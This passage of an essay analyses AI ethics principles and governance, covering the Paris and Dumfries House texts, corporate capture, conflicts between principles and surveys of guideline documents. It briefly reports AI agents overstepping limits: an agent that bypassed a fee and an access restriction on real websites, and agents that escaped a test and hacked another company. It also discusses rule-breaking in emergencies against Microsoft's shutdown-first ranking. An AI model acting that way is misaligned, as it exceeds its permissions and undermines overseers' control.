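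Narrow membership probably made it easier to agree on specific promises, such as those on shutdown mechanisms, because only nine willing governments had to accept them rather than 170. But it also means the promises do not bind Google or Meta, two of the companies for which they would matter most. The American government had already made its own voluntary accord with several large companies in September.

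### The Dumfries House Principles

The most recent set of principles was developed even less publicly. In September 2026, King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, a Scottish estate. *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions on international affairs, organised the meeting and then developed a text in confidential talks with participants. Ditchley published the Dumfries House Principles on 4 December, and the King held a reception at Buckingham Palace.

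Most of the ten headings are easy to accept. As listed in Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), they say that AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design", that its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly, and that power over it "should not be unaccountable". The first principle, that AI is "an essential engine of human progress", places no obligation on AI companies. Neither "secure" nor "unbiased" appears in the headings.

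The explanations underneath are more demanding. People should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions in areas such as health and justice. Faisal (2026) reports in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* that only a human may decide to kill or convict a person, or to refuse them care or liberty. This requirement is close to one of the red lines the EU group dropped in 2019, but it mostly restricts armies, courts and hospitals, and only indirectly the companies that sell them AI.

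The principles have contributors and supporters but no signatories, although some reports say companies signed them. LaCasse writes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the companies "sign on" to the principles, and the BBC counts Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. But Faisal notes that the five-page document has no list of signatories. The convenor's announcement, the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), names none either and refers only to people who "contributed to the development" of the text. KBY Technologies' *Dumfries House Principles* relays a report in which royal sources called the companies' involvement "voluntary support" and not formal endorsement.

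A company is easier to hold to the principles if it has publicly supported them. George Osborne of OpenAI said "we welcome" the principles, so a journalist can quote him if OpenAI ignores them. If a company's staff took part in the talks but the company made no public statement, a journalist has nothing to quote. Those staff may even have objected to a sentence that their company is now supposed to have agreed to.

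It is also unclear how much influence each group had over the wording. Ditchley lists government, academia, civil society and philanthropy among those invited to the reception, but it names six companies that helped with the text and no charity or university. *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published* (D'Cruz, 2026) lists civil society, the technology sector and government as the groups at the September summit, but a group could attend without influencing the text.

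In confidential talks, an executive can admit a weakness or offer a concession without alarming shareholders or tipping off a competitor. A royal host also attracts people who would ignore an ordinary invitation. According to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI credits the King's success partly to royal glamour and partly to Britain's position outside the contest between the United States and China.

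The drawback is that nobody else can learn from the argument. According to Thesis9, the King acknowledged that drafting had involved robust debate and some disagreement. The public would learn more from knowing what the participants disagreed about, and who gave way, than from most of the ten headings. Ditchley could publish a summary of those disagreements without naming anyone.

### How many is "all"?

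People often describe AI principles as global or universally agreed, so the table compares the number of governments involved with the 193 members of the United Nations.

| Text or meeting | Governments | Share of 193 | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | 9 | 5% | Signed |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 | 15% | Endorsed |
| OECD principles, 2019 | 42 | 22% | Adopted |
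| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | At most 88 | At most 46% | Endorsed |
| UNESCO drafting sessions, 2021 | 102 | 53% | Took part |
| UN Global Dialogue, 2026 | Nearly 170 | About 88% | Attended |
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | 193 | 100% | Adopted |

Only the UNESCO text can fairly be described as agreed by nearly all governments, although many of them took no part in negotiating it and the United States was not a UNESCO member at the time. The Dialogue had a very high turnout, but attendance does not show agreement.

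The same few countries also take part in many of these agreements. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN's advisory body on AI looked at seven prominent international AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven rich countries had joined all seven, while 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had joined none. Adding up the endorsements of the seven texts would therefore count Canada and six other countries seven times each and leave out most of Africa.

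Participation in setting technical standards is also uneven. About 40 of ISO's more than 170 national standards bodies can vote on the AI committee it runs with IEC. Any of the others could apply to join, but a country needs experts who can read long drafts and an employer willing to pay for their time. A small country's standards office or a disability charity usually can't spare such people, but large companies easily can, which gives them influence even though each country on the committee has one vote.

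A government may endorse a declaration that its people do not support. The minister who endorses it may represent voters' views, or may have consulted only the trade ministry. This is one reason to include civil society in the discussions, although charities and unions are not elected by the public and may also represent fewer people than they suggest.

### Corporate capture

Corporate capture means that companies shape rules to suit themselves at the public's expense. It can happen without bribery or even bad faith. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how capture happens. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems policymakers consider. Thirteen mentioned ordinary lobbying, and ten mentioned influence over academics, for instance through funding. These counts reflect what informed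 people worry about and don't measure how often capture occurs.

If companies capture a body mainly by shaping its agenda, counting seats will not reveal it. Most of the hundred or so members of the Partnership on AI were non-profits when Access Now, a digital rights group, left in October 2020. Access Now wrote that it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted an outright ban on face recognition and similar technologies that allow mass surveillance, and saw little prospect of the Partnership supporting one. A body that needs the cooperation of companies selling a product is unlikely to call for a ban on it, even if most of its members are non-profits.

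Leaving also had a disadvantage, because a charity that leaves can no longer object to a draft before publication and learns about it when everyone else does. It does keep its independence, and it avoids adding credibility to the result by taking part, which is a form of the token participation that Arnstein described. Access Now could leave and still reach lawmakers in other ways, including through its seat on the EU's expert group. A smaller organisation might reasonably have stayed.

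It helps to include developers in the discussions because they know things about their models that nobody else does, such as which safeguards fail and how quickly they could shut a system down. They can also point out rules that are impossible to follow before those rules are adopted and ignored. The promise in the Paris Declaration to keep shutdown mechanisms working during training would have little effect if no company that trains models had made it.

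Critics of voluntary pledges may still see value in them. According to Thesis9, the computer scientist Stuart Russell welcomed the Dumfries House Principles but told the BBC that companies cannot go on acting as if they alone decide what happens. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind praised the same initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to questions about values, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). Discussing values is useful, but a company that doesn't want regulation has an obvious reason to prefer talking about values.

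Most of the reasons for including developers in drafting justify listening to them, but not letting them delete text. A drafting body can invite companies to give evidence, publish their objections and its replies, and leave the final wording to people who do not sell AI products. The EU code came fairly close to this, with independent chairs and public drafts, although companies still had extra influence because they could refuse to sign.

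Published drafts also make capture easier to detect. Anyone can compare versions of the EU code, see which measures were weakened, and check who had asked for those changes. For the 2019 guidelines, the public knows about the red lines mainly because a member of the group wrote about them out of anger.

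## Where the principles conflict

Principles that every stakeholder group accepts can still conflict. *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from a committee of Britain's House of Lords. The committee considered it unacceptable to use any AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions. Taken literally, this would rule out a tool that diagnoses an illness more accurately than doctors but cannot explain its diagnoses, even if every patient wanted it.

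### Strict, technical and resource conflicts

Whittlestone and colleagues distinguish strict trade-offs, where more of one value always means less of another, from tensions that exist only because of today's technology or institutions. Shortages of money and time belong in a separate category because research won't fix them.

| Type of conflict | What would end it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Only giving something up | Equal error rates and equally reliable flags, when groups have different base rates |
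| Technical | A better method | An accurate diagnostic tool that cannot explain itself |
| Resource | More money, staff or time | A team that can test 40 languages or look for security flaws before a launch, but not both |

A conflict is about resources if it would disappear were the developer given an unlimited budget and as much time as it wanted. If the conflict would remain, but some possible invention would remove it, it is technical.

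People have reasons to misdescribe conflicts. A company that does not want to pay for more testers may present a resource conflict as unavoidable, while one that wants to avoid a hard choice may promise that research will soon make the choice unnecessary. Even a conflict that really is technical requires a decision now because, as Whittlestone and colleagues point out, people can either use the current technology and accept the trade-off or wait and lose the benefits in the meantime.

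### Open weights and Claude Mythos Preview

Publishing a model's weights is the most inclusive way to release it, at least for people with the hardware to run it. They don't have to pay the developer or ask permission. A university can adapt the model to a language that no company thinks is worth the expense of supporting, and a hospital can use it without sending patient records abroad. Neither will lose the model if the developer raises its prices or goes bankrupt. But someone who wants to write malware gets the same benefits, and the developer cannot recall the weights.

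In April 2026 Anthropic did nearly the opposite with Claude Mythos Preview, giving it only to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their software in a programme called Project Glasswing. It cited a leap in the model's hacking ability as the reason. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, the model could find and exploit software flaws on its own. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

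On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. OpenAI planned a similar compromise for its Astra model in September. It would release the model broadly but at first let only trusted testers use its strongest cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

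The argument for restriction is that defenders need a head start. Owners of widely used software who get the model first can repair some flaws before attackers find them. But the head start is short. If open-weight models trailed Mythos Preview by the four to seven months that the British institute measured in August, people could have downloaded a comparable model between August and November.

Restriction also conflicts with inclusion, because Anthropic decided whose software to help secure first. A small hospital needs to find the flaws in its software as much as a bank does and is less able to hire experts. A less flattering explanation for the restriction is that warning about a model's dangerous power also advertises it. Axios notes that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. But a company that wanted only sales would probably not have kept most customers waiting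 for two months.

Part of the conflict is unavoidable. Once everyone has a copy of a file, nobody can withdraw it, and finding a software flaw to repair takes much the same skill as finding one to attack. Leaving virology papers out of the training data may make an open model safer, but leaving out programming would make it useless to people who want to fix software.

Most people who want access, though, need a cheap model that works in their language rather than the weights. A company can offer that on its own servers with safeguards in place. For the few models with a new and dangerous ability, it makes sense to start with a restricted release, because the developer can widen access later but cannot recall weights once they are published. This does not justify keeping ordinary models closed.

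### Filters that block some people more than others

Safety can also conflict with fair treatment when a filter meant to stop abuse makes more mistakes about some people's speech. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap and colleagues trained models on tweets that people had labelled for offensiveness. The models were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The problem began with the human labels, and people who were told a tweet's probable dialect were less likely to call it offensive.

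More recent commercial filters have related faults. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five widely used moderation services. The services often treated words that name a group, such as "black", as signs of hate speech. They blocked too much content that argued against hate, used reclaimed slurs, or was about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. They also missed a lot of hate expressed in coded language, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. Companies update these services, so the error rates may have changed.

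The filters therefore silence some groups and also fail to protect them. Making a filter stricter or more lenient reduces one problem but worsens the other.

Suppose that a service handles a million messages a day, of which 10,000 are harmful. Of the 990,000 legitimate messages, 90,000 are in a minority dialect that the filter often misreads. The operator can choose between two settings:

| Messages blocked per day | Lenient setting | Strict setting | Increase |
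|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful (of 10,000) | 7,000 (70%) | 9,000 (90%) | 2,000 |
| Legitimate, minority dialect (of 90,000) | 900 (1%) | 4,500 (5%) | 3,600 |
| Legitimate, everyone else (of 900,000) | 4,050 (0.45%) | 25,200 (2.8%) | 21,150 |
| All legitimate (of 990,000) | 4,950 (0.5%) | 29,700 (3%) | 24,750 |

The strict setting stops 2,000 more harmful messages but blocks 24,750 more legitimate ones, or about 12.4 for each extra harmful message. It is the better choice only if

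harm prevented by stopping one harmful message > 12.4 × harm done by blocking one legitimate message

The table gives neither of those values. With the same figures, most people would probably accept the lenient setting if the harmful messages were crude insults, but choose the strict one if the messages came from adults trying to groom children.

Which setting is fairer also depends on how unfairness is measured. Under the strict setting, the gap between the error rates for dialect speakers and everyone else grows from 0.55 to 2.2 percentage points. But the ratio between those rates falls from 2.2 to 1.8, which is an improvement if unfairness is measured by ratios.

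Much of this conflict is technical, because a better filter would block more harm and less legitimate speech. Some of it is about money. Under the strict setting, the filter blocks 38,700 messages a day. If a person took 30 seconds to check each one, the company would have to pay about 40 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. But as long as the filter makes mistakes, someone has to decide which mistakes are worse.

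### The withheld cryptographic findings

Transparency conflicts with security when publishing a fact would help an attacker. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it. The companies had been testing unreleased models, and they reported the weaknesses to the US government. They did not name the algorithms affected, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

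Secrecy gives defenders the long time they need to replace a weak algorithm. The owner of a program can often fix a flaw with one update, but a weak algorithm may be built into millions of systems, all of which have to switch to another. The companies want everyone to move to post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist future quantum computers and do not share these weaknesses. Both companies aim to finish their move in the first half of 2027. Britain's timetable gives its highest-priority systems until the end of 2030, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Until then, a hostile government that learned even the name of an algorithm would know where to point its own AI models.

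Outsiders could check very little of this. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. But the centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack needed a quantum computer. As Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, nobody outside knew whether the weaknesses broke the algorithms or only made them slightly less secure. A few days earlier, the security expert Bruce Schneier had warned that even a "bombshell" for cryptographers may not break the encryption on any real traffic (Schneier, 2026, *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*).

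The public therefore had to trust the companies' assurance that there was no immediate threat. It also had to trust that they had reported the weaknesses "promptly", since nobody can check that without the dates.

Secrecy also caused harm. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency called for encryption upgrades to be sped up immediately. The same day, it and two other government offices declared that there was no immediate and widespread threat. These messages left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge the danger, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). Cryptocurrency prices plunged, and rumours spread that banks would be vulnerable within days or weeks.

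Anthropic had been much more open about another set of results, which concern lattices, the mathematics behind several post-quantum standards. It shared them with outside cryptographers on 16 November and published them two weeks later. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the new attack needs a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of two of the standards. The attack threatens nobody for now, though the group expects others to improve it. It was therefore safe to publish, but the public also had less need to know about it than about the weaknesses that Anthropic kept secret.

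When a company publishes an attack, outsiders have good ways to check it. *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) explains that they can run the code for a complete attack and see whether it recovers secret keys. For a subtler speed-up, they may need a machine-checked proof, and experts still have to confirm that the theorem means what it seems to. A company could also demonstrate a complete break without publishing its method by solving puzzles that outsiders set, but the puzzles would reveal which algorithm it could break.

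A better compromise would be to show the findings in confidence to a few cryptographers who work for neither the companies nor the government, and let them publish a verdict on how serious the weaknesses are. Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that researchers formed the Review Group in November to assess advances of this kind. The companies could also promise to publish their methods by a certain date, which they did not do in their statement.

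The Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser, whose company sells encryption products, supports withholding dangerous details but warns against slowing the research itself (Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). One of her reasons is that nobody can contain mathematical discoveries within a few laboratories. This is also a reason not to rely on secrecy for long, since another laboratory may find the same weaknesses and tell nobody.

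The conflict is mainly about timing. Once the important systems have moved to new algorithms, publishing the methods should do little harm, except to people whose encrypted messages an attacker has already copied and stored.

### Sensitive data for bias testing

An auditor cannot compare how a system treats ethnic groups without some information about who belongs to them, as New York's hiring audits showed. Many people prefer not to give this information, some with good reason, since governments have used such records to find and persecute people.

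The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation bans the use of "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Sex and age are not special categories, so a European company can test for sex discrimination much more easily than for racial discrimination.

Article 10(5) of the AI Act added a narrow permission for providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, to use special-category data where "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The provider had to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. It also had to limit and record access, keep the data from other organisations, and delete it after correcting the bias.

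In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus extended this permission beyond the providers of high-risk systems, so a company that uses a hiring tool or develops a general chatbot can now rely on it. The European Commission had also proposed relaxing "strictly necessary" to "necessary". The EU's data protection bodies objected, and the final text kept the stricter wording.

This is a sensible compromise, because banning the use of race does not stop a model from inferring it from other data, such as postcodes. But the data on race that an auditor is allowed to use may still be missing. Suppose that 2,000 people apply for jobs, 60 of them belong to a minority, and half of those 60 decline to state their ethnicity. If the tool selects six of the remaining 30, their selection rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 34%. If it selects 25% of everyone else, the auditor cannot tell whether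 it treats the minority worse, better or the same.

Better technology can ease most of the conflict. For instance, an independent body could hold the sensitive data, run the tests and give the company only the totals. It could also add a little random noise to the totals, so that nobody can work out an individual's ethnicity from them. But noise that hardly affects the result for 2,000 people can swamp the result for 30. Technology therefore can't remove some of the conflict for very small groups, which may have the most to fear from both discrimination and exposure.

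### Ranking, weighing or specifying

On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct meant to guide its own models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The code's fixed ranking puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). A model must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. An agent that obeyed this ranking would not have bypassed a fee or an access restriction on real websites, as Claude did.

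A ranking is predictable, and users can't easily argue a model out of it. But it lets a trivial gain in the top value outweigh any loss in the values below it. For example, an agent might be moving patient records out of a failing data centre when its permission expires, with nobody available to renew it. Under the draft it should stop, even if the hospital loses the records. Microsoft may be right to accept that, because an agent that breaks rules in emergencies will also break them when it wrongly believes there is one. The ranking also doesn't help with choosing between transparency and security, or with deciding how strict a filter should be.

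Agreeing on a ranking of the five principles would be hard. Rudschies, Schneider and Simon (2021), in *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate*, found that public bodies, experts and private companies have different priorities. They also warn against choosing the "primary" principles by counting how often each appears in published guidelines, because this leaves out many other principles.

Weighing each case separately avoids ranking the principles in a rigid order. A company can choose the strict filter for a children's game and the lenient one for a forum where adults discuss politics. But two companies, or two managers at the same company, may decide identical cases differently, and whoever does the weighing can favour themselves. Whittlestone and colleagues accept cost-benefit analysis as only part of the process, because values are vague and putting numbers on them often hides a judgement.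 Anyone who assigned a value to a blocked message, for example, would already have made most of the decision about the filter. Whittlestone and colleagues also want extensive public involvement in strict trade-offs, which would be difficult when the trade-off involves secret findings about cryptography.

Specification means narrowing a principle until it gives an answer for a particular kind of case. For example, a company can read the EU's rule on sensitive data and find out what it may do. The objection is that the people who write such rules cannot foresee every case. California's list of reportable incidents looked precise, but it did not cover AI agents that escaped from a test and hacked another company. Writing the rule also reopens the original disagreement, as the dispute over "strictly necessary" showed.

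Specification seems best for decisions that many organisations face repeatedly, such as how to test a hiring tool, because a rule agreed once can be used many times. Somebody has to weigh a new problem like the cryptographic findings, preferably with an outside reviewer. Fixed rankings are most useful for the few limits that an AI agent should not reconsider in the middle of a task.

Whichever method people choose, Whittlestone and colleagues want them to state the tensions openly. They argue that lists of principles can make a debate look settled when their drafters have only postponed it. When a conflict is named, researchers can see where a better method would help, and people who disagree can find out what they disagree about. But drafters who name one may lose signatures, since a government that endorses both openness and security might not endorse a sentence about which one gives way.

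One text does acknowledge that its principles may conflict. It is an undated draft declaration, hosted on the French government's website, for the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, a project led by France and Canada that later became the Global Partnership on AI. The draft lists ten shared values and says that "they may be in tension with one another" and that participants will need to set priorities "as appropriate". It does not identify these tensions or explain what would be appropriate. For example, a government deciding whether to support the release of a powerful model's weights could cite either the sixth value, which encourages investment in open models, or the seventh, which calls for digital security.

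## Where the principles are vague

The phrase "as appropriate" in that draft declaration is vague because it leaves a government free to do almost anything. People also call a principle vague when it is unclear which cases it covers, when one of its words has several meanings, or when they cannot agree on what the word should mean. These are different faults, and fixing one often doesn't fix the others.

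### Four faults called vagueness

A word has borderline cases when it clearly applies to some things and clearly doesn't apply to others, with no sharp boundary between them. Suppose a newspaper promises to label articles that AI wrote. An article that a chatbot produced from a one-line request needs the label, and one in which software corrected two commas does not. But if a reporter wrote the draft and a chatbot rephrased a third of the sentences, it is unclear whether the article needs the label. The newspaper can solve this by choosing a cutoff, even if a slightly different one would have been just as good.

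A word is ambiguous when it has several distinct meanings. "Unbiased" can mean free of systematic error, fair to different groups or politically neutral, so two officials can agree on every fact about a hiring tool and still disagree about whether it is unbiased. To resolve this, they only need to say which meaning they intend.

A principle can also be clear but too general to act on. "Hospital AI must be secure against attack" is easy to understand, but it doesn't tell a hospital manager whether to encrypt records, limit which files the model can open, or pay people to try to break in. Solving this problem takes more detailed rules rather than definitions of the words.

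The hardest fault to fix is lasting disagreement about what a word should mean. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie described words, such as "art" and "democracy", whose users keep arguing about the proper meaning, with good reasons on each side, even when they understand one another perfectly. These words express approval, so nobody wants to give them up, and they describe things with several parts, which people rank differently. "Fair" fits this description. One recruiter may think a fair hiring tool ignores sex, while another thinks it should allow for obstacles women faced earlier in their careers. A committee could write either view into a definition, but people who held the other view would say the definition had got fairness wrong.

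An employer still has to choose how to set up the tool. Since no definition can settle the dispute, the employer should explain why it made that choice and who had a say in it.

### What the surveys counted

Several teams have counted how often each principle appears in published lists. The best-known count, by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), covers 84 documents. They found 27 through web pages that listed such texts, 28 through Google searches, 17 by following references, and 12 by watching for new publications until April 2019. They included only texts in English, German, French, Italian and Greek, so a list published only in Chinese or Portuguese was excluded. The United States and the United Kingdom produced more than a third of the documents. African and South American countries were represented only through international bodies.

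One researcher tagged every relevant passage. Of the 3,457 tags, 1,180 concerned ethical principles, and two researchers sorted these into eleven categories. *AI Ethics Guidelines* (Ienca and Vayena, 2020), written for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, repeated the exercise with 116 documents. The table shows the five most common categories in both surveys.

| Principle | 84 documents (2019) | 116 documents (2020) |
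|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 (87%) | 101 (87%) |
| Justice and fairness | 68 (81%) | 97 (84%) |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 (71%) | 84 (72%) |
| Responsibility | 60 (71%) | 79 (68%) |
| Privacy | 47 (56%) | 74 (64%) |

The percentages are very similar, but the second survey does not independently confirm the first. The two surveys have two authors in common, and the second reused the first's categories and took it as one of its starting points for finding documents.

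Neither survey found a principle that appeared in every document, but a third, by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard, found that all 36 of the prominent documents it covered included something about fairness and non-discrimination. The choice of documents probably explains the difference. Prominent general lists tend to mention everything, whereas the 84 documents included narrower texts, such as a Norwegian regulator's report on AI and privacy. Corrêa and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide AI Ethics*, later reviewed 200 documents and sorted their contents into 17 principles, of which transparency was again the most common.

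Fjeld started her survey after noticing that the same vocabulary kept recurring. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020), she recalls wondering "how similar was it really?" Counting labels cannot show how similar the principles are, because each label covers so much. In the 2019 survey, "justice and fairness" included inclusion, non-bias, accessibility, diversity and the right to redress. A list whose only demand was accessible websites and one whose only demand was a right of appeal would both have counted towards the 68, although a developer could meet either demand and ignore the other. Safety and security both went under non-maleficence, so the survey put four of the five words that drafters so often repeat into just two categories.

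Documents can even give opposite advice under the same label. Trust appeared in 28 of the 84 documents. One of these said that AI needs trust to fulfil its potential, while another warned against trusting AI too much.

The 2020 survey also compared regions using software that counted a theme as present if a document contained a single matching word or phrase. Under that rule, the sentence "This guide does not cover security" could count as a reference to avoiding harm.

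Both teams also read the documents closely and reported less agreement than the totals suggested. On transparency, for example, Jobin and colleagues found that some documents called for developers to disclose source code, while others called for disclosure of a system's limitations, the laws that applied to it, or investments in AI. The private sector proposed most of the technical solutions, while data protection offices and non-profits were the main supporters of audits. Ienca and Vayena separated calls for algorithms that experts can understand from calls for openness by the people who build and use them. A company that publishes a tool for interpreting its model but keeps its police contracts secret meets only the first demand.

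The surveys may also make the field look vaguer than it is. The 2020 survey excluded legislation and official standards, which are most likely to have precise wording. It also excluded texts from intergovernmental bodies, such as the OECD principles.

### Agreement without shared reasons

A shared vocabulary can be useful even if people interpret it differently. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended agreeing on a result without agreeing on the reasons for it. Three judges might all rule that a firm wrongly dismissed a worker, one because she had a right to speak freely, another because such dismissals harm the economy, and the third because an earlier court had ruled that way. If they first had to agree on a theory of justice, they might never decide the case. The losing side also gives up less, because the ruling does not reject its whole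 view of the world.

AI policy has produced some agreements of this kind. A Christian democrat can support the EU's ban on social scoring out of concern for human dignity, a liberal out of fear of state power, and an engineer because he thinks the scores would be inaccurate.

The signatories of most AI principles agree on an abstract word but disagree about results. Sunstein discussed this kind of agreement, pointing out that people who all favour racial equality may be divided over affirmative action. He thought such agreements could be valuable in constitutions, where a country adopts a phrase such as "freedom of speech" and leaves the details for later. That works largely because courts can decide particular cases. No court decides what the OECD principles or the Rome Call require. The EU's AI Act is much closer to a constitution in this respect, because regulators and judges can settle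 what its general terms mean.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls asked how citizens with irreconcilable religions and philosophies could live under the same basic terms. His answer was an overlapping consensus, in which people support those terms for moral reasons drawn from their own worldviews. He contrasted this with a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only until it is strong enough to get something better.

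The Rome Call is perhaps the best candidate for an overlapping consensus, in Rawls's sense, on AI. A Vatican body was among its first signatories, and Jewish and Muslim leaders joined in 2023. Each could find support for the Call's principles in their own tradition. But Rawls required people to accept the same terms, and the Call explains "inclusion" in two ways.

Rawls also expected support to survive a change in the balance of power. The United States rejected the Paris summit's statement and endorsed the less demanding New Delhi declaration a year later, which looks more like bargaining than support of that kind. Rawls was writing about citizens and the main institutions of a democracy rather than companies. A company has no worldview, although its staff do, and a new board may see no reason to keep the last one's promises.

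So Sunstein's and Rawls's arguments support narrow agreements such as the ban on social scoring better than they support general lists of principles.

### Why medicine may be a poor model

Many lists of AI principles resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice. Those principles have influenced medicine, but in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argues against expecting similar results in AI, because AI development lacks four things that medicine has.

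Doctors and patients both want the patient to get better, and doctors have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. AI companies owe that kind of duty to their shareholders. If an insurer buys a model to score applicants, the applicants are not even the developer's customers. Hospitals need money too, but Mittelstadt argues that strict regulation stops them from sacrificing patients' health to get it.

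Medicine also has a long professional history in which scandals led to better rules. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. AI developers come from many fields with different customs, and they may never learn how their design decisions affected people.

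Medicine also has the advantage of tested methods for putting principles into practice. Ethics committees, licensing boards and past cases help a hospital turn the principle "respect autonomy" into a procedure for obtaining consent. Methods for building values into technology existed in 2019, but researchers had studied them mainly in universities, not in companies launching products.

Finally, medicine has ways to hold people accountable. A doctor can lose the licence to practise, and a patient can sue for malpractice, but a software engineer expelled from a professional association can usually carry on working.

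Mittelstadt concludes that nobody should celebrate a consensus that hides "deep political and normative disagreement". He adds that even if AI development had everything medicine has, turning a principle into a requirement would take new value judgements at each stage. Accepting the principle does not mean accepting those judgements. For example, all 193 members of UNESCO adopted a text that calls for transparency, but none of them thereby agreed that companies must publish their training data.

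This second argument holds up better today than the comparison with medicine. AI companies now face fines under European and Californian law, so the claim about accountability is weaker than it was in 2019. More methods exist too, but they can work badly, as New York's bias audits show, some of which used invented applicants. The difference in aims has changed least. The historical difference is real, but it doesn't show that AI is unsuited to principles, because medicine also once lacked these institutions and took a long time to build them. Mittelstadt does not think the gaps are permanent, and his recommendations include licensing developers of high-risk systems.

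### Are the principles useless?

Munn (2022) argues in *The uselessness of AI ethics* that the principles are meaningless, because a company can define their terms to suit a product it has already designed. Even the oil and gas industry, for instance, promotes its use of AI in the name of sustainability. He also calls the principles isolated, because engineers learn little ethics at university and then join an industry with a record of sexism and racism. Finally, he calls them toothless, because companies face no penalty for breaking them. In 2019 Google announced an outside council to review its projects against its AI principles, but gave the council no power to stop a project.

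Munn's boldest claim is that the principles do harm, because writing them uses money and expertise that could have gone to better work. He prefers broader work, such as consulting the communities that AI harms most and questioning who holds power over AI. He also prefers narrower work, such as testing a face-analysis model on people with different skin tones or publishing a datasheet explaining where a dataset came from.

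These criticisms fit many of the texts, but Munn's conclusion is too strong. He wants transparency and accountability, and transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 documents in the 2019 survey. So the lists often name the right aims, and the problem is putting them into practice. When he argues that principles waste resources, he also assumes that the money would otherwise have gone to audits, but a company that publishes principles to improve its image might have spent it on advertising instead.

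The lack of penalties is a weakness, but other institutions can correct it. A regulator can write a principle into a licence, and a customer can write it into a contract. Some vagueness is useful because sensible measures of fairness often conflict, and the best measure for a medical test may be wrong for bail decisions. A general principle can cover both uses, provided each developer has to choose a measure, publish it and give reasons.

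*In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* offers a different defence, which is that principles can also shape a profession's culture, so that its members are readier to accept and follow rules from outside. It largely concedes that principles are a poor starting point for detailed rules. The defence is plausible, since an engineer who already thinks fairness is part of the job will probably resent a bias audit less. But principles cannot shape a company's culture if nobody there has read them, and a claim about how people behave needs evidence from workplaces.

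More recently, scholars have disputed whether the principles are ethical at all. Downes (2025), who writes about online education, argues that the usual "ethical AI principles" express a specific political agenda. Others replied to his later paper on the subject. Monett (2026), in *On machine unintelligence and ethical principles*, worries that people are devaluing the role of ethics in making AI products. *A matter of principle* mainly objects to the meaning that Downes implicitly gives the word "principle", so the term itself is also open to dispute.

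Downes's criticism is hard to combine with Munn's, because a meaningless principle cannot do much for any political side. But the choice of which principles to list can be political even when the principles require nothing. A government that leaves "inclusive" out of a declaration, for example, has taken a position, even if the word would not have obliged it to do anything.

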